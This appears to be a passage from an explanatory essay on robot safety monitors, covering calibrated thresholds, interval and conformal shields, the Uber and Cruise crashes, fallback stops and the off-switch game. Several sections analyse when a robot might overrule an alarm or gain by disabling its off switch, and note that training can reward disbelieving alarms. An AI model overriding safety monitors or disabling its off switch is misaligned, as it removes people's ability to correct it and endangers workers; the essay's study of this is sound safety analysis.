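A threshold computed from costs has its intended meaning only if the monitor is calibrated near that threshold. *When to Act* (2026), a paper on assistive robots, shows that if a robot acts only when its confidence exceeds some level, and the calibration error there is small, the share of its actions that are correct is at least that level minus a small margin. The costs for an assistive device are the reverse of the arm's. A needless push could unbalance the user, while a missed one leaves the device passively following the user, so the device should act only when its confidence is very high.

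The relevant risks for the arm are far below 1%. To be 95% confident that a risk is under 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent checks without a collision, all in the same kind of situation. Few factories will have that many checks for every combination of lighting, clothing and part.

One way round the problem is to skip the stated risks and choose the threshold by its results. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for a robot that either acts or defers, by minimising

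$$J(\tau) = C_{\text{err}} \cdot \text{Risk}(\tau) \cdot \text{Cov}(\tau) + C_{\text{def}} \cdot (1 - \text{Cov}(\tau)).$$

Cov is the share of decisions on which the robot acts when its uncertainty threshold is τ, Risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong, and the two C's are the costs of an error and a deferral. When the cost of an error was low, the best threshold was 1.0, which accepts every prediction. When an error cost 20 times as much as a deferral, the best threshold was 0.236. The uncertainty score needn't be calibrated, because engineers measure the error rate at each threshold, but they need recorded errors to do so. The formula also assumes that every deferral costs the same and ignores failures of the fallback policy.

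A monitor can also be calibrated but too coarse. The detector in the first section's table could only sound an alarm, which meant a 4.7% risk, or stay silent, which meant a risk of about 0.001%. With the costs above, the arm should stop at every alarm and go ahead at every silence, so it would never slow down. Derner found a similar effect when the only measure of confidence was a vote among ten answers from the same language model. The votes were often unanimous, and for two of six model configurations even a unanimous vote didn't meet the threshold, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

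### Allowing only what is safe across a range

All of this averages over the ways the monitor might be wrong, which requires a probability for each. A more cautious alternative is to keep a range of possible error rates and allow only actions that are safe across the whole range. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal build a shield this way. They assume that engineers know how the robot and its surroundings move but have to estimate the detector's error rates from labelled data.

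Suppose the arm's detector misses the worker in 2 of 100 test images. The estimated miss rate is 2%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.24% to 7.0%. With 20 misses in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%. The shield keeps such an interval for every combination of true state and detector output.

While the robot runs, the shield also keeps a range of possible beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every possible state. When the robot acts, the shield updates the range using the known dynamics. When the detector produces an output, the shield applies Bayes' rule with every belief in the range and every error rate in the intervals. The exact set of results soon becomes too complicated to track, so the shield solves a series of linear optimisation problems to find a simpler set that is sure to contain it.

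Scarbro and Mangal work through a case with two states, which could be an empty aisle and an aisle with a worker in it. The shield starts with a belief of 0.4 to 0.6 that the aisle is empty. The detector then reports nobody. It does so 70–90% of the time when the aisle is empty and 20–40% of the time when a worker is there. The lowest possible new belief in an empty aisle combines the lowest starting belief with the least favourable rates:

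$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.538.$$

The highest combines the opposite extremes:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.871.$$

If driving down the aisle is safe only when it is empty, and the designers require a 60% chance that an action is safe, the shield blocks it, because 0.538 is too low. A shield that used the middle of each range would compute 0.727 and allow it. (Real thresholds would be much higher. The experiments used 50% to 95%.)

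The intervals describe the detector's behaviour in each state, so they stay valid when the robot changes its habits and meets some states more often. Such a change can break the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on. But the intervals account only for the error that comes from using a limited number of test images. If steam raises the miss rate to 30%, the true rate lies outside the interval and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the guarantee applies, it weakens with every step the robot takes.

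### What the extra caution buys

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield in simulation. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows the centreline of a runway using a camera. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid of 49 cells but receives only three different observations, so each one fits many positions. A run ended as failed, stuck or safely finished. This table gives each shield's results at the threshold that produced the fewest failures in 200 runs:

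| | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Every possible state | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |

The single-estimate shield applies Bayes' rule with one error rate for each combination. The shield in the last row, which Carr and colleagues developed, ignores probabilities and requires safety in every possible state, so it treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. It prevented most failures on both tasks, but no run finished.

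On Obstacle, the range prevented about 10 failures in 100 runs and left 28 more runs stuck. That is worthwhile if a failure is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a stuck run. At the arm's ratio of 1,000 to 1, the range is clearly worthwhile, but by the same reasoning the shield under which no runs finish is even better. When a quarter of runs fail even with the careful shield, as on TaxiNet, the sensors aren't good enough for the task. Scarbro and Mangal suggest the same, because a single camera reading still leaves several positions plausible.

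The range shield's advantage on TaxiNet is also less certain than it appears in the table. Raising its threshold from 90% to 95% should have made it safer, but failures rose from 25.5% to 34%, so some of the difference between shields may be due to chance. In a separate set of runs with intervals of various widths, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the range shield and 29.5% for the single-estimate shield, but the range shield left 19.5% of runs stuck, compared with 0.5% for the single-estimate shield.

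When the researchers chose thresholds to maximise finished runs, 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs finished with the single estimate, compared with 53% and 31% with the range. On a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, the type of shield made almost no difference.

Computing the range is also slow. It took 83 milliseconds a step on TaxiNet, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single estimate, and would be too slow for an arm that makes 15 decisions a second. A faster version that tracks 500 sample beliefs took 21 milliseconds and failed in 26.5% of runs, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst case.

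### Conformal shields

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a simpler way to guard against a range of possibilities. Conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. The shield then allows an action only if it would allow that action in every state in the set. If the worker could be on the left or the right, given the image, the arm may do only what is safe in both cases.

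Designers don't have to model how the detector errs, but a higher confidence level produces larger sets, and a larger set is less likely to have any action that is safe for all its members. Like other filters that intervene, the shield can invalidate its own calibration data. Recalibration with the shield running is left to future work.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with their own on a version of TaxiNet that used different camera data, so these figures don't match the earlier ones:

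| | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Range of error rates | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single estimate | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield either blocked nearly everything or prevented few failures, with little in between. It uses only the latest image and gives every state in the set equal weight, whereas the other two shields also use earlier images and weight the states by probability.

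### Averaging or preparing for the worst?

Averaging works best when the robot will face the same kind of choice many times and engineers know how often each kind of error occurs. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the ideal case as one where the aim is to minimise average loss and there is plenty of data that people trust to reflect the conditions of use. An arm with a million recorded handovers under the same lighting is close to that. If it always prepared for the worst, it would lose performance guarding against hazards that hardly ever occur. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) similarly reports that a planner whose range of possible threats never narrowed tended to overestimate risk and act too cautiously.

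The case for worst-case reasoning is strongest when nobody can defend a probability. Suppose the factory starts using a new cleaning spray, and no one knows whether it will fog the lens. The "one in five" in the first example would then be a guess, and the arm's decision would depend on whether someone had guessed one in eight or one in ten. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should keep such doubts separate from ordinary chance and judge each action by its worst average result across the possibilities. They point out that ordinary Bayesian updating can make a robot confidently wrong if none of its models is right. In an environment with this kind of doubt, their agent had a smaller worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward than classical learners did. The experiments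 covered only simple problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the agent's surroundings, so they provide little evidence about robots.

Worst-case reasoning still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide where the range of possibilities ends. If the range includes a detector that misses everyone, the arm can never move near people. A possibility at the edge of the range also counts fully, whether its chance is one in five or one in a million.

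Because the handover arm can slow down, the two approaches differ less than one might expect. If the risk is somewhere between 0.05% and 0.5%, the arm should slow down under both. They give different answers only when the range extends past 0.8%. Suppose the risk is probably 0.05% but could be 2%. Under worst-case reasoning the arm should stop, while under averaging it should slow down as long as the chance of the higher figure is below about 38%. Few people would put the chance that high without evidence of a serious fault, so in this case the choice of method determines what the arm does.

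There are also compromises. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, replace the average in a safety filter with

$$R_\beta[C] = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta C}\right],$$

where C is an uncertain cost and β sets how much weight bad outcomes get. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows, it approaches the worst case. Take the arm that was unsure whether going ahead would cost 0.1 or 4.1, with an average of 0.5. At β = 0.1 the formula gives 0.58, so the arm still goes ahead if its only alternative is to stop at a cost of 1. At β = 1 it gives 1.95, so the arm stops. The switch comes at a β of about 0.45, and no experiment can tell the designers whether that is too cautious, because β expresses a preference.

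Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, instead make the agent more cautious the more it still has to learn. Their agent guards against a range of models around its best guess, and the range shrinks as evidence accumulates. In their example, an agent can sprint or crawl across a bridge. Sprinting loses 1 point, crawling loses 20, reaching the far side earns 100, and falling loses 1,000. Crawling always works, but sprinting leads to a fall if the surroundings are hostile. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the surroundings aren't hostile.

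An agent that simply averaged would switch at the same point as the cautious one. For the averaging agent, sprinting is worth 1,100α − 1,001, where α is its confidence, and crawling is worth 80, so the two are equal at α = 1,081/1,100, or about 98.3%. The extra caution has no effect on the switch because the range of models allows for a fall while crawling as well, which lowers the value of both actions equally. Caution changes a decision only if the doubt counts more heavily against one action than another. A robot arm that doubts its person detector therefore has a reason to stop only if stopping depends less on that detector than going ahead does.

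## May a robot overrule an alarm that it believes is false?

The handover arm has held a bracket still for a minute because its detector keeps reporting a worker beside the coat hook. But the shape hasn't moved, and a laser scanner detects no legs under it, which suggests it is a coat. If the arm simply averaged over the possibilities, it might go ahead.

A one-way rule would forbid that. Under this rule, doubt about the monitor may make the robot more cautious than the monitor advises, but never less. If the monitor gives a risk r_m and the robot's own estimate is r_o, the filter acts on

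$$r = \max\{r_m,\; r_o\}.$$

Evidence of an error can tighten UNISafe, ACoFi, and Cao and Bansal's filter, but it can't loosen them beyond their ordinary settings. Averaging would allow such loosening, so this restriction needs a separate justification.

### Why doubt should only add caution

Using the losses given earlier, a stop loses 1 and a collision loses 1,000. Take the detector from the first section, whose alarms are real only 4.7% of the time, and assume that ignoring a real alarm leads to a collision. Going ahead after an alarm then has an expected loss of 47, so the arm should stop even though about 95% of its alarms are false. Being "95% sure" that an alarm is false only restates this base rate. To justify going ahead, the robot needs evidence that brings the risk of a collision below 0.1%. Such evidence must be about 50 times as likely to appear with a false alarm as with a real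 one.

Engineers in other fields also avoid accepting rare disasters in exchange for better everyday performance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score for software agents, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They note that aviation and nuclear engineers often design systems to enter a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold.

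A second argument is that training can reward the robot for disbelieving alarms. Designers reward the task policy for delivering parts, and every alarm delays a delivery. If the same training also shapes the robot's estimate of whether an alarm is false, the robot will usually get more reward by disbelieving it. In the earlier example of 100,000 checks, a robot that disbelieved every alarm would be right 1,998 times and wrong 99 times. If its training includes few cases like those 99, it will learn to disbelieve alarms.

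Even an estimate with no such bias gets too many chances to be wrong. If the arm had a 1% chance of wrongly dismissing a real alarm at each of its 15 decisions a second, independently of the others, it would have a 53% chance of doing so within five seconds.

The robot's doubt about an alarm may also come from the same faulty perception that caused the danger. Suppose the monitor has its own laser scanner, while the task policy steers by the camera. The task policy slows down for workers the camera detects, so when it proposes to move into one, the camera has usually missed her. The camera will therefore show nobody at most real alarms as well as at most false ones. If it misses the worker at 80% of real alarms and correctly shows nobody at 98% of false ones, its evidence lowers the risk only from 4.7% to 3.9%. A second sensor that missed only 1% of workers, and whose errors were unrelated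 to the camera's, would lower it to 0.05%.

### What the rule costs

That last figure, a risk of 0.05%, is also an argument against the rule. At that risk, going ahead has a better average outcome than stopping. A strict one-way rule discards good evidence along with bad, so it makes the robot do worse by its designers' own figures.

When hazards are rare, good evidence will usually favour going ahead despite the alarm. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case. Over 11 months, an air traffic system in West Africa produced 315 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false.

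Under this rule, adding monitors also means that more safe actions are blocked. If any of five independent checks can stop the arm and none can release it, and each wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, together they will block 9.6%. A persistent error, such as the coat, leaves the arm stuck until someone intervenes. The fallback can also cause harm, for instance if the arm freezes while a worker's sleeve is caught in the gripper.

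People who work with frequent false alarms may start ignoring the real ones. In a driving experiment reported in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, some participants received warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. At the third event, drivers whose first two warnings had been true moved over faster than drivers who had received at least one false alarm. It made no difference whether they had received one or two.

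*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two experiments on spotting road hazards. In the first, the warning system sometimes missed a hazard. In the second, it also raised false alarms, and participants ignored its cues whether its overall reliability was high or low. Together the two studies suggest that a few false alarms can cause much of the loss of trust, so halving their number may restore little of it.

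But false alarms don't always have this effect. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic control facilities, 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not fail to respond more often. The drivers and controllers could usually check the road or the radar screen for themselves. A worker can likewise see that the arm has stopped for a coat, but may then look for a way to switch the detector off.

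### The Uber crash

Uber's self-driving division had false alarms in mind when it programmed its test cars to wait before braking hard. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

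| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | 44 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
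| 0.02 | 39 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

The one-second delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told investigators it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

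It is unclear how much the delay contributed to the death. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. By the time the software recognised the emergency, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits.

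Earlier braking could still have reduced the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20, if the brakes had reached that level at once. But the software limited how fast braking could build up, so the speed would have fallen only to between 30 and 35 mph. The larger error was that the software tracked an object for more than four seconds without recognising that it was about to enter the car's path.

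The software also had no specific evidence that this alarm was false. It treated every emergency of this kind as a possible false alarm. The crash is therefore weak evidence against a robot that overrules an alarm only when a good independent sensor contradicts it. It is much stronger evidence against continuing at nearly full speed while waiting for a check that may not happen. Uber relied on the operator for that check, and she had been looking down for five of the last six seconds.

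The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a rule against braking when braking could only lessen an impact, and had also removed another layer of protection. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed ideal sensors.

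Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The investigators don't say whether false alarms contributed to any of these. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept Volvo's system on and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so this doesn't show how often the cars would have braked needlessly at the higher speed.

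### The off-switch game

The arguments so far treat the alarm as evidence about a hazard. Another line of research asks when a robot should let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Write U for the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off, and π(U) for the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

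$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting then gives the robot the benefit of every good action and none of the harm from bad ones, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because it can infer from being switched off that the action would have been bad for her.

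People make mistakes too, and these can reverse the result. Suppose a handover is worth 1 if it is good and −5 if it is bad, and the overseer misjudges either kind equally often (the figures are invented):

| Robot's confidence that the handover is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 36% |
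| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 4.8% |

The more confident a robot is that the alarm is false, the more reliable its overseer must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, the first robot waits and the second acts. But if the second robot is overconfident, it needs correction more than the first and still doesn't wait for it. If the true probability that the alarm is false is 90%, acting is worth only 0.40, while waiting would have been worth 0.76.

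Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here π′ is how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from the information her interventions carry, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss that would result if her interventions were random. The paper's example of an overseer who fails this test and shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

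In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less. Too little uncertainty is dangerous because the robot may defer too rarely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about her preferences.

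### A person detector is not an overseer

The off-switch game is a poor model for the handover arm when the detector takes the place of the person. In the game, the robot is unsure what the person wants, and her choice reveals it. The arm already knows that workers don't want to be hit. It is unsure whether a worker is there, and when the detector mistakes a coat for a person, the alarm gives no information about what anyone wants.

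Their errors also follow different patterns. The error-prone person in the game mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, but a detector is no less likely to err when the arm is carrying a blade than when it is carrying a foam pad. The detector can also repeat the same error thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas a person who walks over to the hook will probably recognise the coat.

The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might gain by disabling the switch, consulting those sources and then deciding for itself. Because the arm has other sensors, the theorem doesn't prove that the arm should obey the detector.

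But engineers chose the detector's threshold, and workers stand near the arm because they expect it to stop. An arm that overrules an alarm also overrules their decision about how much risk to accept. This gives the robot a reason to ask them when the detector seems wrong, and the game supports asking if they can judge the situation reasonably well. The reasons to obey the detector in the meantime are still that the harms are unequal and that the robot is poorly placed to judge its own doubt.

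### Who or what may release the arm

A workable compromise is to keep the one-way rule for the robot's own doubt but give the filter a separate way to clear an alarm. Engineers choose this release in advance, and the task policy can't influence it. The release could be a second sensor whose errors are unrelated to those of the perception system in doubt. If that sensor is a laser scanner, clear returns from the wall and floor behind the hook are much better evidence that the space is empty than simply detecting nobody. Detecting nobody isn't enough to clear the alarm, because dark overalls may absorb the beam.

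A person could also release the robot, provided she checks it first. The release button should be where she can clearly see the gripper and the space around it. If she clears 20 alarms a shift and 19 are false, she may soon press the button out of habit. After the Tempe crash, Uber put two people in each test car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. A factory could similarly require a second person to confirm a release, though this would take longer.

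A short re-check can resolve many alarms without human help, as long as the fallback policy stays in control during the check. Using the losses from the previous section, slowing down at a 4.7% risk loses 4.9 on average, compared with 1 for stopping, so the arm should stop first. If an independent sensor then lowers the risk to 0.05%, the arm should resume at reduced speed, which has the lowest average loss at that risk. Looking again with the same camera from the same place adds little, because the coat will resemble a person in every image. Retreating from the hook and looking from another angle could help.

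Without a release, the arm has to leave the part undelivered. Microsoft has proposed a similar principle for AI models in general. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published in September 2026, would require models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027. However, the code doesn't cover what a robot should do with a heavy housing that it is already holding over someone's hands.

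When the arm obeys an alarm it thinks is false, it can record the images, each sensor's readings, its own risk estimate and how the alarm ended. Engineers can then move the coat hook or retrain the detector. They should have someone relabel the images rather than count every released alarm as false. If workers have been pressing the button without looking, some of those images will show a real person, and retraining on them as empty scenes would teach the detector to miss people.

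## What should the robot fall back to, and when is stopping dangerous?

When the handover arm responds to an alarm, its fallback policy determines how it moves. Stopping in place works well in an empty aisle, but if the arm has pinned a worker's fingers against a bench, stopping keeps them pinned.

### From slowing down to cutting the power

The table lists six fallbacks, starting with the one that disturbs the task least:

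| Fallback | What must still work | When it can hurt someone |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Motors, and enough sensing to steer | Someone is already in the way |
| Hold position | Motors and joint sensors | The arm is pressing on someone |
| Retreat | Motors, joint sensors and a clear path | Someone has stepped behind the arm |
| Take a stable posture | Motors, balance sensors and some free space | Someone is within reach of the movement |
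| Make a controlled stop, then switch off | Motors until the halt, brakes afterwards | The robot or its load needs power to stay up |
| Cut the power at once | Brakes | The robot coasts, drops its load or falls over |

The fallbacks at the bottom depend on fewer parts, but they aren't always the safest, and they disrupt the task most because someone usually has to restart the robot afterwards. Slowing down disrupts the task little, as the earlier figures showed, but the robot keeps moving and still relies on its sensors. A power cut works even if every camera and computer on the robot has failed. A sensible rule is to use the mildest fallback that is safe in the present situation and relies only on parts there is no reason to doubt.

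Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, used a similar ladder. Documents that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator list five "degraded states", ranked by how well the car can still drive. The car finishes its shift after a trivial fault, returns to the depot under stricter limits after a tolerable one, and pulls over after a more serious one. If it loses part of its main driving system, a backup slows it gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. If it loses the whole system, it stops quickly in its lane.

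The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for machinery. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately and lets brakes and friction halt the machine. A category 1 stop uses the motors to halt the machine, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to halt the machine, but leaves the power on afterwards so that they can hold it in place.

A category 1 stop is gentler than category 0, but it depends on a controller that can still brake the motors. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power if the stop takes too long. Category 0 doesn't depend on the controller, but the robot can't move itself or its load to a safe position first. An object in free fall drops about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so an arm can sag noticeably before its brakes engage.

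### When stopping does harm

A walking robot may fall if it loses power. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries loads in factories and warehouses. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how it added an external safety controller to an early version and found that the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company still kept these robots behind barriers.

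Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers at a safe distance from people. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and it can move out of their way, stand still or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected".

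Sitting down makes sense for a robot that can lift 50 pounds, because a seated robot would fall a much shorter distance if it lost power. But sitting down takes time, and the robot has to detect the person first. A missed detection would prevent all three responses. Agility says developers need to measure how often such AI functions fail and detect failures during operation. The company is also helping to write a safety standard for robots that must balance actively.

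The handover arm doesn't have to balance, but its gripper has a similar problem, because neither staying closed nor opening when the power fails is right for every moment of a handover. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps hold of a heavy housing, but also of a trapped finger. A gripper that opens without power frees the finger but drops the housing.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own, and recommends that engineers approve the ways out of it beforehand. For the handover arm, they might choose these:

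| Moment | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Driving with a part on board | Slow down, then make a controlled stop |
| Holding a part above a worker's hands | Keep the grip, hold position, then draw back slowly |
| Worker is taking the part | Keep still, and let go once she carries the weight |
| Gripper has closed on a finger | Support the part if possible, and open the gripper |
| Arm is pressing a hand against a bench | Back off the way it came, then stop |

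The arm should be able to tell these moments apart without its camera, for instance with force sensors in its wrist and gripper. Otherwise a dirty lens could both trigger the alarm and make the arm choose the wrong response.

### Securing the fallback in advance

A robot may be unable to reach a safe state by the time its monitor raises an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails. The drone can land safely in a field, but if it is over a busy road at that moment, it is too late to reach a field.

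Their solution builds on model predictive control, in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. At each step, their robot makes two plans. One pursues the task. The other takes the robot to a recovery set, a group of states in which it can stay safe without the suspect sensor, such as standing in a field with the rotors off. This fallback plan may use only measurements that stay accurate when the learned perception fails. The two plans must start with the same move:

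$$u_0^{\text{task}} = u_0^{\text{fallback}}.$$

That move advances the robot's task and is also the first step of a fallback plan. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of that plan. Otherwise, it looks for a new pair of plans.

The fallback plan has to work wherever the robot might really be, given the normal errors of its perception. Suppose the arm's gripper is moving at 1 metre per second towards a hand that is 40 centimetres away and keeping still, and that the camera's distance estimate is normally within 5 centimetres. The arm can therefore count on only 35 centimetres. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so one more step at full speed (a fifteenth of a second) followed by braking takes

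$$\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 0.32 \text{ metres},$$

which is just short enough. After that step it can count on only about 28 centimetres, so it has to slow to 0.94 metres per second before taking another. If the camera fails at any point, the arm can still brake in time using its joint sensors alone.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone's vision failed as it was landing. With a fallback plan, it aborted and flew up into open space, while a drone whose controller assumed vision would always work crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. Using the method, it kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after losing its vision came down on the road.

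The simulated drone had a perfect monitor that always knew when its vision had failed. For a real monitor, Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using recorded runs in which perception failed. The monitor only has to catch the first failure in a run, because the robot then stops using the suspect sensor for good. The chance of missing that failure is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + d,$$

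where δ is a level the engineers choose, n is the number of recorded failures, and d measures how far the conditions differ from those in the recordings. Keeping the first two terms within 5% takes at least 20 recorded failures. Nobody can put a tight limit on d without further assumptions.

They tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera and brakes to a halt if the monitor raises an alarm. Its perception network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in which rain, snow or darkness could degrade the images, and tested it on 900 more. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the aircraft braked, it would otherwise have failed. The other stops were needless, usually because the perception error was real but harmless. The monitor almost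 never raised an alarm without a perception error.

The method's assumptions would be harder to meet for the arm. An empty field stays safe after the drone lands, but people walk around a factory floor. The arm's joint sensors measure its position accurately but can't detect a worker who has just stepped behind it, so retreating using only those sensors is risky. Its closest equivalent to a recovery set is standing still with the part secured, where people can easily walk around it.

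### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco chose its fallback using the same perception that had just failed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. Within a tenth of a second, it started moving again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

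Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause, and filed its analysis with the regulator. After a frontal collision of this kind, the software should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. After a side collision, which it rated as less severe, it would pull over. It classified the collision by the position where it had last tracked the object. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

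The software needed her location. Recognising her as a pedestrian wouldn't have helped, because the software already responded to a collision with any object that wasn't a vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian. The car's map also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane, so the car kept going even though it was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. It stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

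The car had also asked for remote help, but Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it set off without waiting for an answer. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic, though the investigators didn't establish this. He thinks it was a mistake to let a car move after any impact that might have involved a pedestrian.

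The case for that view is strong. A car needs only a collision sensor to stay put after any possible contact with a person, but this car had to know exactly where she was to choose between two manoeuvres. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Staying put blocks a lane and may expose passengers to traffic, but in this crash it would have prevented the dragging. Similarly, after an unexpected contact, the handover arm could move only to relieve pressure until someone has looked.

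### Asking a person

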